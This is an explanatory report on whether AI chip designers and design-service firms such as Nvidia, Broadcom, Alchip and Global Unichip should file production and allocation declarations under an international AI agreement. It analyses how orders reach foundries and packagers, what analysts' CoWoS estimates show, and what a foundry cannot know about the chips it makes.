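# AI Chip Designers and Design-Service Firms as Declarants in an International AI Agreement

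## How AI chips are made and what a production declaration is for

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the matrix arithmetic used in training and running AI models. Developers of the most capable models use thousands of these chips, which is why most proposals for an international agreement limiting AI centre on them. Other inputs are harder to track. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up hardly any space. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so inspectors can count them.

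The company that designs an AI chip usually pays another company to manufacture it. Designers that work this way, such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, are called fabless, and the companies that manufacture their chips are called foundries. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Governments that want to know how many AI chips exist could ask the foundries, the designers, or both. The proposals published so far rely mainly on the foundries.

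### From a design file to a server

The designer's engineers write an accelerator's logic in a hardware description language, a kind of programming language for circuits, and then turn it into a layout that fixes where every transistor and wire goes. The final handover of that layout to the foundry is called tape-out. The layout determines the patterns on a set of masks, the stencils through which the foundry's lithography machines print each layer with light. A mask is difficult to change secretly. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the factory would normally know of such a change, because software enforces approvals and physical tests check for anomalies.

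Some designers do not deal with the foundry themselves. They hire a design-service firm, such as Broadcom or Alchip, to turn their design into one that can be manufactured. The design-service firm often orders and delivers the chips too, so the firm named on the foundry's order (the customer of record) may differ from the firm that the chips are made for and that will use or sell them (the end customer).

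The foundry prints the design onto wafers, silicon discs that each carry many copies of a chip. An advanced wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory, so customers book capacity well ahead. A wafer allocation is factory or packaging capacity that a supplier has promised to a customer for a future period.

Next, the foundry or a contractor tests each copy with fine probes, and a saw cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022 that treaty proposals often use as a unit of measure, has a die of about 814 square millimetres. About sixty dies of that size fit on a standard wafer, and the share that work is called the yield. Small changes in yield considerably change the number of working dies. A thousand such wafers give about 48,000 working dies at an 80 per cent yield and about 45,000 at 75 per cent.

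A logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it in quantity. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the memory stacks in one unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to it at comparable scale or yield. An H100 contains one logic die and Nvidia's later Blackwell accelerators contain two, so the number of logic dies alone does not give the number of chips. Some units also fail during packaging, which can waste a good die and the memory around it.

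Some of this work goes to packaging houses, also called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies), which package and test chips after the foundry has made the wafers. Packaged chips that pass the final test go to an electronics manufacturer such as Foxconn or Quanta, which mounts them on boards and builds the boards into servers.

At several of these steps one company holds the goods while another owns them. Contracts differ, but a common pattern looks like this:

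| Stage | Who holds the goods | Usual owner | What there is to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | Foundry, until it delivers | Wafers started and finished |
| Wafer test and cutting | Foundry or packaging house | Foundry, or the customer of record after delivery | Good and bad dies |
| Memory production | Memory maker | Memory maker, then the buyer, often the designer | HBM stacks |
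| Packaging | TSMC or packaging house | Depends on the contract; often the customer of record | Units started, finished and scrapped |
| Final test | Packaging or test house | Customer of record | Units passed and failed |
| Server assembly | Electronics manufacturer | Designer, server brand or cloud company | Boards and servers |

A designer can thus own a large stock of AI chips without ever having one in its building. It knows about them through purchase orders, invoices and stock records, while the factory takes its figures from the machines that handled the wafers.

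### Why an agreement would count new chips

With a production declaration, inspectors know how many chips the factories made and can ask where each one went, as in a warehouse audit. They subtract stocks, losses and deliveries from production to find how many chips are unaccounted for. Without a production figure, a government could submit a list of data centres that has no false entries but omits a secret one, and inspectors would be unable to tell whether the list was complete.

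Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, do a rough version of the subtraction. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remainder to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too. That would leave on the order of a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

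A million chips is a very loose bound. According to the same source, satellites reliably detect facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand chips is one in two thousand of the world total, so a production count that was wrong by 1% could hide twenty such facilities. A violator would not need even that many chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and by its figures 1,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about twelve days. The paper argues that the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. A production declaration therefore has to be far more accurate than a market estimate to be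 of much use.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise against relying on direct searches for data centres. Advances in distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, will probably let a violator spread its chips over many buildings, and a lost chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance. Chip production is much more concentrated. They estimate that fewer than twenty facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

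Counting new chips does not account for those already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and they hold that monitoring new production alone is therefore insufficient. Monitoring production and finding existing chips are complementary, however. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if no new chip can escape monitoring, the search for hidden facilities has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Otherwise, the search must continue for as long as new chips leak.

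### What current proposals ask of factories and designers

Article VI of the complete draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers chip production. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip factories and key inputs, so that every new AI chip is tracked immediately and until it is installed in a declared cluster. Monitoring would start with fabrication, cover high-bandwidth memory, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, and continue through sale, transfer and installation. At any facility where tracking is not feasible or not in place, production of AI chips would halt until the technical body declares the tracking arrangements acceptable.

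The draft also allows the treaty's Executive Council to limit total annual output, to keep a country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. Under such a limit, the production figure would serve both as the starting point for tracking and as the test of whether the factories had kept to the cap. The draft does not settle the definition of an AI chip, the list of facilities or the monitoring methods, which it leaves to annexes.

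In their notes to the article, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with HBM production, logic die fabrication and the steps after it (packaging, testing, server assembly), along with inputs such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. HBM is a sensible place to start because some of the same processes also produce smartphone chips, and a large amount of HBM is one of the features that distinguish AI chips from them.

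A foundry that cannot satisfy the monitors faces a halt and loses its AI business, so it has a strong reason to keep good records. Article VI puts no comparable pressure on a designer whose order records are inconsistent, and it names no reporting duty for designers. It does cover sales and transfers, and because designers do much of the selling, a government would presumably need some figures from them to comply. The draft does not settle which figures or in what form.

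Other parts of the same proposal also apply to designers. Article VIII would restrict work on more powerful or more efficient AI chips, which would limit designers' research. An appendix on finding existing chips calls for several years of sales records from "AI chip manufacturers and distributors", and its examples include Nvidia and AMD, neither of which manufactures its own chips. These records would resemble a designer's report, but they would cover only chips already sold, not orders in progress or reserved capacity. They could also miss chips that a company designs for itself and installs in its own data centres, since those chips are never sold.

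Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals, including the draft treaty. Six proposals include tracking of chip production, and three include inspections of chip factories. Only two, one of them the draft treaty, would cap production. The comparison has no row for reports by designers. This suggests that nobody has thought of them but does not prove it, because Koopmanschap and Barten grouped many specific measures under broad headings, and a designer's report could fall under one of them. The comparison also misses some detail about factories. It does not list the draft treaty as including factory inspections, even though Article VI puts the factories under monitoring.

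Three of the other proposals in the comparison show more exactly where the reporting duties fall.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, would require declarations from organisations that own or use AI computing on a large scale, such as major AI companies and cloud providers. Google would have to report because it runs large clusters, not because it designs chips. A designer that only sells chips would have nothing to declare. Inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction. Where verification depends on security features inside the chip, designers might have to disclose their designs so that the other side could look for backdoors, but this would not show how many chips they had ordered. Baker and colleagues also list documents from data-centre suppliers as a possible way to find hidden sites, but they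 class this as a supplementary measure, too limited or too easy to evade to rely on heavily. A chip designer's records might count as such documents.

Scher and Thiergart ask more of the supply chain. Companies in key parts of it would register their production facilities with a central verifier. Inspectors would visit chip factories, audit inventories and check that capacity matched what the owners claimed. Firms along the chain would also document each time they transferred or stored components. This last duty could well apply to a designer that owns dies stored in another company's warehouse. But it covers only components that already exist, so it would not cover an order for next year's wafers. Inspectors would evaluate chip designs only if the agreement relied on mechanisms built into the chips.

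*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, identifies the toolmaker ASML and the foundry TSMC as the choke points in the supply of AI hardware. It does not include designers in that group. Koopmanschap and Barten credit the report with both production tracking and factory inspections, but it focuses on a later stage, when the chips are in a data centre, and on how a state could prove what they are computing without revealing its secrets.

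On production, these proposals come close to a manufacturer-only declaration, in which only foundries, memory makers and packaging houses report output. There is a good case for requiring reports only from these manufacturers, because their factories are few, they handle the goods themselves, and their reports could be partly checked against one another. The HBM stacks that memory makers ship should roughly match the stacks that packagers use or hold. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking from fabrication onwards, combined with controls on transfers and factories, is technically sufficient to keep new chips under control.

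Their analysis assumes, however, that governments carry out the scheme properly, and it does not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A factory could make a mistake, and a government could pressure one to distort its figures. It also matters how much a factory can know about where a finished chip goes after it leaves. In a designer declaration, a designer or design-service firm would report its orders, allocations, receipts, stocks and deliveries. Inspectors could then attempt a reconciliation, comparing two parties' reports of the same goods and explaining the differences. The declaration would cost money and expose commercial secrets, and the designer's records might only repeat what the factory had already reported. The question is whether a declaration by the firm that orders the chips adds anything to one by the firm that makes them.

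## Who places the orders for AI chips

Designers' declarations would differ greatly between companies. Nvidia designs its accelerators, orders them from TSMC and sells them under its own name, so its records run from the first reservation to the final sale. Google also designs accelerators, but Broadcom orders most of them, and Google's stock records may begin only when the finished chips arrive.

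Who places the orders depends on the customer's contract with the design-service firm. A customer first pays an engineering fee, called NRE (non-recurring engineering), for the work on its design. If it also wants the firm to deliver chips, it signs a turnkey contract. The firm then buys the wafers and packaging, and sometimes the memory, and charges a price for each working chip. It is the customer of record and usually owns the goods between the foundry and delivery. A customer that pays only for engineering has to place its own orders.

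Five design-service firms matter most outside China. Broadcom and Marvell, both American, also sell their own networking chips. They own designs for the circuits that move data on and off a chip at high speed, and customers find these designs hard to replace. MediaTek of Taiwan earns most of its money from smartphone chips and recently moved into AI accelerators. Alchip and Global Unichip, also Taiwanese, mainly sell design services.

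TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity or who has booked it, so the public evidence on orders consists largely of analysts' estimates. *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a Morgan Stanley note from May that circulates online as a repost, estimates how the 2026 supply of CoWoS packaging is divided among customers. The estimates are based on checks with suppliers in Asia, and Morgan Stanley does business with companies it covers. The note's row labels are the closest public substitute for the names on TSMC's order book, though a label could also reflect who did the design work.

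These estimates count CoWoS wafers. A CoWoS wafer is the round base on which the packager mounts dies and memory before cutting it into finished units, and it is separate from a wafer of logic dies. Chan and colleagues assume that one CoWoS wafer holds 14 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators or 8 of its larger Rubin accelerators.

### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia is the customer of record at TSMC for both logic wafers and packaging. It also books packaging at two packaging houses, Amkor and ASE. Chan and colleagues put its 2026 total at 875,000 CoWoS wafers, including 165,000 at those two firms.

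Nvidia also commits to memory purchases directly. Those commitments had reached $160 billion by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. The figure presumably includes memory other than HBM.

Nvidia's balance sheet and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Nvidia owns memory stacks, bare dies and partly packaged units at the same time. Nvidia reported inventories of $25.8 billion in April 2026, up from $21.4 billion in January. The January figure consisted of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating component use treats the accelerator share of the raw materials as mostly high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and counts a die as Nvidia's work in process once TSMC delivers it. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the work in process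 has already reached packaging. The finished accelerators go to server manufacturers and cloud companies.

AMD also orders for itself, but its packaging bookings are a poor guide to how many accelerators it will sell, because ordinary server processors now use advanced packaging too. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), cites later Morgan Stanley estimates in which AMD's total rises from 130,000 wafers in 2026 to 530,000 in 2027. AMD's Venice server processor accounts for 50,000 of the 2026 wafers and 270,000, or about half, of the 2027 wafers, and packaging houses rather than TSMC handle that work. Without Venice, AMD's bookings still more than triple, from 80,000 to 260,000. A declaration that listed only reserved packaging wafers would mix the two products, whereas AMD's own order records would separate them.

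### Google's two routes

Google designs the architecture of its accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Broadcom has long done the physical design, placed the orders with TSMC, and sold the chips to Google. In April 2026 the two companies extended the arrangement. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) discloses a long-term agreement to "develop and supply" future generations of TPUs, and another to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks up to 2031.

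Google buys finished TPUs, so unfinished ones are probably in Broadcom's accounts. Epoch AI does not use Google's inventories to estimate TPU production because outside partners have the chips manufactured. Neither Google nor Broadcom has disclosed who pays the memory makers for the HBM.

Other companies also use the chips Google designs. From 2027 the AI company Anthropic will get access, through Broadcom, to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU-based computing capacity. Broadcom says the parties are discussing the deployment with "certain operational and financial partners", but it does not say who will own the machines. Google could design a chip that Broadcom orders, a financing company owns and Anthropic uses.

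MediaTek provides a newer route. It is developing a TPU for Google, code-named Zebrafish, and Longport's summary of Morgan Stanley's research puts the start of mass production in the second half of 2026. Chan and colleagues expected TSMC to give MediaTek more packaging capacity for the chip in both 2026 and 2027.

Google is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, but Chan and colleagues have no row for it in their estimates for the largest customers. In a separate table by product, they assign 145,000 CoWoS wafers to Google's Ironwood TPU and 80,000 to Sunfish, both through Broadcom, and 40,000 to Zebrafish through MediaTek. The total of 265,000 wafers is about twice AMD's and second only to Nvidia's.

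According to Chan and colleagues' figures, TPUs take 225,000 of Broadcom's 290,000 wafers. 华尔街见闻, however, describes network switch chips as Broadcom's main products in CoWoS and mentions the TPU as an additional business.

### Amazon under three names

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs its Trainium accelerators at Annapurna Labs, a chip company that Amazon owns, with support from Marvell and Alchip. Chan and colleagues give Annapurna and Alchip separate rows, each with an AWS label, and put Marvell in a row that does not mention Amazon. Their estimates, in thousands of CoWoS wafers, are:

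| Row | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, earlier estimate | 2026, May estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS/Annapurna | none | 60 | 50 | 62 |
| AWS/Alchip | 16 | 5 | 30 | 26 |
| Marvell | 18 | 15 | 37 | 17 |

Alchip's row fell by about two thirds from 2024 to 2025, although the two AWS rows together quadrupled. Amazon had apparently begun to book capacity in Annapurna's name. Anyone who tracked Amazon by Alchip's row alone would have wrongly concluded that Amazon was giving up on its own chips. Similarly, between the two versions of the 2026 estimates, Marvell's row lost more than half its wafers, but the three rows together fell by only a tenth.

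Marvell's row very probably includes some of Amazon's chips. Chan and colleagues put all Trainium bookings for 2026 at 100,000 wafers, 70,000 at TSMC and 30,000 at ASE, but the two AWS rows add up to 88,000. Marvell has 12,000 wafers of CoWoS-R, the type of packaging that Annapurna uses, and adding them gives exactly 100,000 in total and 70,000 at TSMC. Chan and colleagues do not make this connection.

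The later estimates in 华尔街见闻 are the same 88,000 for Annapurna and Alchip in 2026, and 126,000 for 2027. The estimate for Marvell rises from 17,000 to 64,000. The article calls Annapurna and Alchip Amazon's two product lines, although Annapurna is a subsidiary and Alchip is an independent company with other customers.

If the rows match the names on the suppliers' orders, an inspector who asked the factories for Amazon's 2026 bookings would find only 62,000 of the 100,000 wafers, even if every factory answered honestly. A declaration from Amazon covering all Trainium chips would reveal the gap, and declarations from Alchip and Marvell would account for the other 38,000 wafers. Public information does not show who buys Trainium's HBM or who owns the unfinished units, and the answers may differ between the three channels.

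The split keeps changing. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that AWS had sent more AI chip designs to TSMC and that Annapurna had received more 3-nanometre capacity there. Chan and colleagues thought a small production run of Trainium4, the next generation, was possible in 2027 and expected Alchip to benefit.

### Global Unichip and its largest shareholder

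Global Unichip (GUC) has its customers' chips made at TSMC, its largest shareholder, which owns about a third of the company. According to TechNews' *向台積電下訂產能、CPO 技術有望深化，外資改點讚創意* (2026), an American broker estimated in June that GUC had booked about 60,000 CoWoS wafers for 2027. Chan and colleagues gave a figure of 14,000 for 2026. The broker thought the booking was probably for a cloud company's new chip. It expected three or four customers to bring in revenue on the scale of $1 billion over the next two years, and named Google, Tesla, Meta and a Chinese maker of driver-assistance systems.

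GUC had apparently reserved enough packaging for several hundred thousand large accelerators, and outside analysts could only guess who the customers were. TSMC may know more, since it has to check the design before it makes the masks. But inspectors would find GUC's declaration a weaker check on TSMC's, because TSMC owns shares in GUC, which gives the two companies a common interest, and both answer to the same government.

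### OpenAI's first chip

In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, an accelerator for running AI models rather than training them. OpenAI (2026) says it designed the chip "from scratch" but also that the two companies co-developed it. Broadcom did what the announcement calls silicon implementation, which is roughly the engineering work a design-service firm usually does. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributes the boards and racks. An agreement that required "the designer" to report would have to specify which of these tasks counts as designing.

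The announcement does not name the foundry or the firm that orders from it. Broadcom's usual practice suggests that it places the orders and owns the unfinished chips. OpenAI plans the first deployment by the end of 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, mentioned data centres with Microsoft and other partners. The chips could therefore go from a packaging plant to Celestica and then to a partner's data centre without OpenAI taking delivery.

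### Chinese routes

Huawei designs its Ascend accelerators through its subsidiary HiSilicon and has them manufactured at SMIC, China's largest foundry. It also builds servers and runs a cloud service, so one company can be the designer, customer of record and user of the same chip. Huawei announced in 2025 that later Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design. Those chips would not use HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, so a reconciliation that relied on those three memory makers' shipments would miss them.

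Cambricon is a conventional fabless designer without Huawei's server and cloud businesses. Chan and colleagues link the growth of China's AI chip companies to supply from SMIC and larger prepayments by customers. They estimate the use of CoWoS and similar packaging by customer, but do not break down SMIC's capacity in the same way.

VeriSilicon of Shanghai licenses ready-made circuit blocks and designs chips for others. It also offers to manage production, ordering from the foundry and delivering finished chips, much as GUC does. A Chinese internet company could therefore have an accelerator made without appearing as the foundry's customer.

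Chinese companies also use foreign design-service firms. Alchip once took processors designed by the Chinese company Phytium to TSMC for manufacturing, and Chan and colleagues found that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with global design-service firms on a custom chip. If such a project reached production, a Taiwanese or American firm might place the order for a chip that a Chinese company would use.

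The following table summarises the routes. Because the contracts are confidential, the entries with "probably" are inferences from who sells to whom.

| Chip | Who designs it | Customer of record | Who reserves capacity | Who buys the HBM | Who owns unfinished goods | Who receives the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia accelerators | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia, after the foundry delivers | Server makers and cloud companies |
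| AMD accelerators | AMD | AMD | AMD | Probably AMD | Probably AMD, after the foundry delivers | Server makers and cloud companies |
| Google TPU, Broadcom route | Google with Broadcom | Broadcom | Broadcom | Undisclosed | Probably Broadcom | Google; Anthropic gains access from 2027 |
| Google TPU, MediaTek route | Google with MediaTek | Probably MediaTek | MediaTek | Undisclosed | Probably MediaTek | Google |
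| Amazon Trainium | Annapurna with Marvell and Alchip | Annapurna, Alchip and probably Marvell | The same three | Undisclosed | Probably differs by channel | Amazon |
| Chips of GUC's customers | The customer with GUC | GUC, under turnkey contracts | GUC | Depends on the contract | Probably GUC | The customer |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | OpenAI with Broadcom | Probably Broadcom | Probably Broadcom | Undisclosed | Probably Broadcom | Data centres of Microsoft and other partners |
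| Huawei Ascend | Huawei | Huawei | Huawei | Huawei | Probably Huawei | Huawei and its customers |
| Cambricon accelerators | Cambricon | Probably Cambricon | Probably Cambricon | Undisclosed | Probably Cambricon | Chinese cloud and internet companies |
| Chips of VeriSilicon's customers | The customer with VeriSilicon | VeriSilicon, if it manages production | VeriSilicon, if it manages production | Depends on the contract | Probably VeriSilicon, if it manages production | The customer |

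### How suppliers allocate capacity

Before placing an order, the customer of record sends the foundry a forecast of the wafers it will want in each coming period and revises it as its sales prospects change. The foundry compares the forecasts with the capacity it expects to have and promises each customer a share. Purchase orders for particular quantities follow closer to production. 华尔街见闻 reports that chip companies now negotiate with TSMC more than a year ahead, and that supply of CoWoS falls about 20% short of demand. In a shortage, customers have a reason to ask for more than they need, so a forecast is weak evidence of what a company will build.

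An accelerator's designer must reserve logic wafers, packaging and HBM for the right times, and its share of the supply of each can differ a great deal. 华尔街见闻 cites UBS estimates that Nvidia will take 30% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2027, up from 10% in 2026, while Broadcom's share rises from 10% to 16%. Nvidia's share of packaging is forecast to fall over the same period. A declaration of packaging allocations alone would therefore give the wrong idea of which company was expanding fastest in logic wafers.

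Some of the promised capacity does not exist yet. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) described market talk in July 2026 of at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027. TSMC had not yet decided which equipment makers would supply the machines, which take at least seven to nine months to deliver. A machine ordered that month would arrive in February 2027 at the earliest.

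Long-term contracts and prepayments make the promises more binding. Hudson Labs' *Key Changes and Red Flags*, a comparison of Nvidia's filings, puts the company's supply and capacity commitments at $279 billion in July 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier. In November, Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported commitments of $390 billion, and a total of $540 billion to suppliers and customers. These sums show how far ahead Nvidia has committed itself, but inspectors could not convert them into a number of chips because the supply commitments, by Hudson Labs' account, also cover data-centre infrastructure and manufacturing facilities. The underlying contracts would specify how much of each component Nvidia had ordered and for when.

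The same future chips can also be reserved at several points in the supply chain. Amazon told investors in the spring of 2026 that customers had reserved Trainium4 capacity before it was available. Those customers hold a promise from Amazon, and Amazon or Alchip holds one from TSMC for the same chips. If every firm declared its allocations and inspectors added them up, they would count those chips several times. To avoid this, each entry would need to identify the supplier's promise that it depends on.

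A customer that no longer needs its share of capacity can release it. During the ramp-up of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Morgan Stanley analysts reported that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because of weak demand. According to Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*, the analysts thought Nvidia could have it converted to CoWoS-L. CoWoS-S connects the dies through one large piece of silicon, while CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges set in a cheaper material. The supplier may therefore have to refit the line before another customer can use released capacity, and the same wafer slot may yield a different number of the new customer's chips.

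Packaging work also moves between suppliers. Chan and colleagues had expected Amkor to package 30,000 wafers for Broadcom and 10,000 for MediaTek in 2026. By May they had removed both entries and raised the two firms' allocations at TSMC, because they now expected TSMC to keep all the TPU packaging. Server processor orders, however, are moving from TSMC to Amkor, ASE and ASE's subsidiary SPIL because TSMC gives accelerators priority, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026).

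TSMC would know that Amkor was no longer doing a job only if the customer told it. The customer of record knows about both suppliers, so a dated history of its allocations would let inspectors see that 40,000 wafers at TSMC had replaced 40,000 at Amkor. If inspectors had only the factories' forward bookings, taken on different dates, they could easily count the same wafers twice.

### Analysts' estimates for 2026 and 2027

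The figures below are Morgan Stanley analysts' estimates, in thousands of CoWoS wafers. The May column comes from Chan and colleagues, and the other two from the later set in 华尔街见闻.

| Customer in the estimates | 2026, May estimate | 2026, later estimate | 2027, later estimate | What the capacity is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 875 | 780 | 1,222 | Accelerators, server processors, network switches |
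| Broadcom | 290 | 300 | 484 | Google TPUs, networking chips |
| AMD | 130 | 130 | 530 | Accelerators and Venice server processors |
| Annapurna and Alchip for AWS | 88 | 88 | 126 | Amazon Trainium |
| MediaTek | 40 | 40 | 180 | Google TPUs |
| Marvell | 17 | 17 | 64 | Custom chips, probably some Trainium |
| Global Unichip | 14 | 14 | 60 | Custom chips |
| Xilinx (part of AMD) | 10 | 10 | 10 | Programmable chips |
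| Cisco | no row | 5 | 6 | Networking chips |
| Others | 15 | no row | no row | |
| Total | 1,479 | 1,384 | 2,682 | |

华尔街见闻 rounds Nvidia's 2027 figure to 1.2 million, but the 442,000 increase it reports implies 1,222,000, which makes the column add up. Nvidia's share of the total falls from about 56% to about 45%, even though its volume grows by more than half. In August, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reported the same expectation from Morgan Stanley and attributed AMD's gain to demand for processors that run AI agents. The 60,000 wafers for GUC match the broker's estimate in TechNews, but that broker may well be Morgan Stanley, in which case the match is not independent confirmation.

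Chan and colleagues label the same 2026 estimates "allocation" in one place, "capacity demand" in another and "consumption" in a third, so it is not entirely clear what the numbers measure. The difference hardly matters to an investor, but an inspector would need to distinguish what the supplier promised, what the customer asked for and what the factory processed. A declaration form would therefore need a line for each.

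Reports can also get the units wrong. *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技 on the Morgan Stanley figures from June, gives Nvidia's 2027 CoWoS-L capacity as 910,000 chips, 40% more than in 2026. That is exactly 40% above the 650,000 wafers in Chan and colleagues' table, so the unit must be wafers. Reporting the figure as chips understates the number of accelerators roughly tenfold.

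TSMC does most of the packaging, but not all of it. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) contains a November forecast that 26 million high-end cloud accelerators will ship in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8% of them, which leaves about 3.7 million for other firms. Intel competes for this work, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it has won packaging orders for Google's next TPU. Amazon seems less inclined to move away from TSMC. According to DIGITIMES's *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾？* (2026), an Amazon chip executive was still backing TSMC and other Taiwanese suppliers in early December and urging them to expand faster.

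UBS estimates total CoWoS demand at 1.307 million wafers for 2026 and 2.475 million for 2027, about 6% and 8% below Morgan Stanley's later figures. The gap for 2026 alone is 77,000 wafers, or between 600,000 and 1.1 million large accelerators at 8 to 14 per wafer. That is similar to the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out in a hidden cluster.

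## What a factory does not know about the chips it makes

TSMC knows what it made, for which order and on which machines, whereas analysts have to estimate its output. Whether inspectors also need the designers' figures depends on what a foundry cannot find out, and it is easy to exaggerate how much that is.

### What a foundry knows for certain

A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, described the process generation, or node, as "immediately verifiable by the foundry" when it issued a rule on foundries that January. The foundry also knows how many wafers it started and finished, how large each die is, and which firm placed the order and paid for it.

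These facts let the factory check some of what a customer tells it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. A 500-square-millimetre die at that density would have about 49 billion. The estimate is rough because some circuits are packed more tightly than others, but a customer could not pass off a die of that size as a small one.

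The foundry also has the layout of every die it makes. If someone opens a computer and finds an unexpected die inside, the foundry can match it to an order, as TSMC apparently did in 2024. It is much harder to work out from an order which computers the dies will end up in.

A foundry could therefore give inspectors a good count of dies by type and customer of record without any help from designers. It would lack the following information:

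| What the foundry may not know | Who is more likely to know |
|---|---|
| What the finished chip can do | The designer |
| What the die will become if another company packages it | The packaging house and the designer |
| Who stands behind the customer of record | The design-service firm |
| Where the finished chips go | The company that sells them, then each later buyer |
| What the customer has ordered for later from other suppliers | The designer or design-service firm |
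| How many dies and chips the customer has in stock | The customer, and any company storing them |

A manufacturer-only declaration would also cover packaging houses and memory makers, so it would leave smaller gaps than a foundry's report alone.

### What the chip can do and what it will become

Since October 2022, US rules have required a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds to China. A foundry that makes a chip for another company has to find out whether the chip exceeds those thresholds, and often depends on the customer's description. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign that a product very likely needed a licence, whatever the customer said about its performance.

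By January 2025 the agency had concluded that foundries still could not reliably judge the performance of the chips they made. Contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing confidential material such as the customer's design file. Even a foundry that is allowed to study the file can find it hard to judge performance from it. The agency did not explain why, but a layout shows shapes and wires, while performance also depends on clock speed, how many circuits the designer switches on, and the memory.

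The agency also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance thresholds, so the warning sign does not cover them. A customer can also get around the transistor limit by ordering dies just below 50 billion transistors and hiring a packaging house to combine them into a controlled product. Two dies with 49 billion transistors each would make a unit with 98 billion, more than an H100.

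The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that contracts "could" prohibit the analysis, but did not say how often they do. It was justifying a new rule, and it named no contracts or companies in this part of its reasoning. The packaging problem is more certain because it follows from how multi-die chips work.

An international agreement could solve some of this without involving designers. Governments could override contract terms that stop a foundry from examining a design. They could also define AI chips by features that factories can measure. The US agency moved in that direction, preferring to rely on the node, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count of the packaged product, which the foundry and the packaging house can work out together. But such a definition could include chips that have little to do with AI, because smartphone and server processors also use advanced nodes.

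Designers could explain which of their chips should be exempt, but inspectors would have to treat their explanations with caution. The US agency's main worry was that designers would misdescribe their chips. It made companies headquartered in China and certain other countries ineligible for its list of approved designers because, it said, they might come under "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". Testing a sample of the finished chips would provide better evidence than the designer's description.

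Packaging houses can fill much of the gap in what a foundry knows about packaging if they report what they receive and what they build from it. The January 2025 rule encouraged foundries to keep dies with packaging houses that the US government had approved. According to TechNode's *New US sanctions halt TSMC shipments to more mainland China chip design* (2025), TSMC told many Chinese designers that it would suspend shipments of chips at 16/14 nanometres and below unless an approved house packaged them. Under an international agreement, the gap would remain for dies sent to a packaging house that was outside the agreement or reported falsely. The designer would normally know where those dies went, because it has to arrange the packaging.

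### Who is behind the order and where the chips go

When a design-service firm places an order, the foundry's engineers may learn whose chip it is, and its export-control staff may ask, but the foundry can make the wafers without knowing. Not knowing could matter a lot when a company's orders are split among three names, as Amazon's Trainium orders apparently are.

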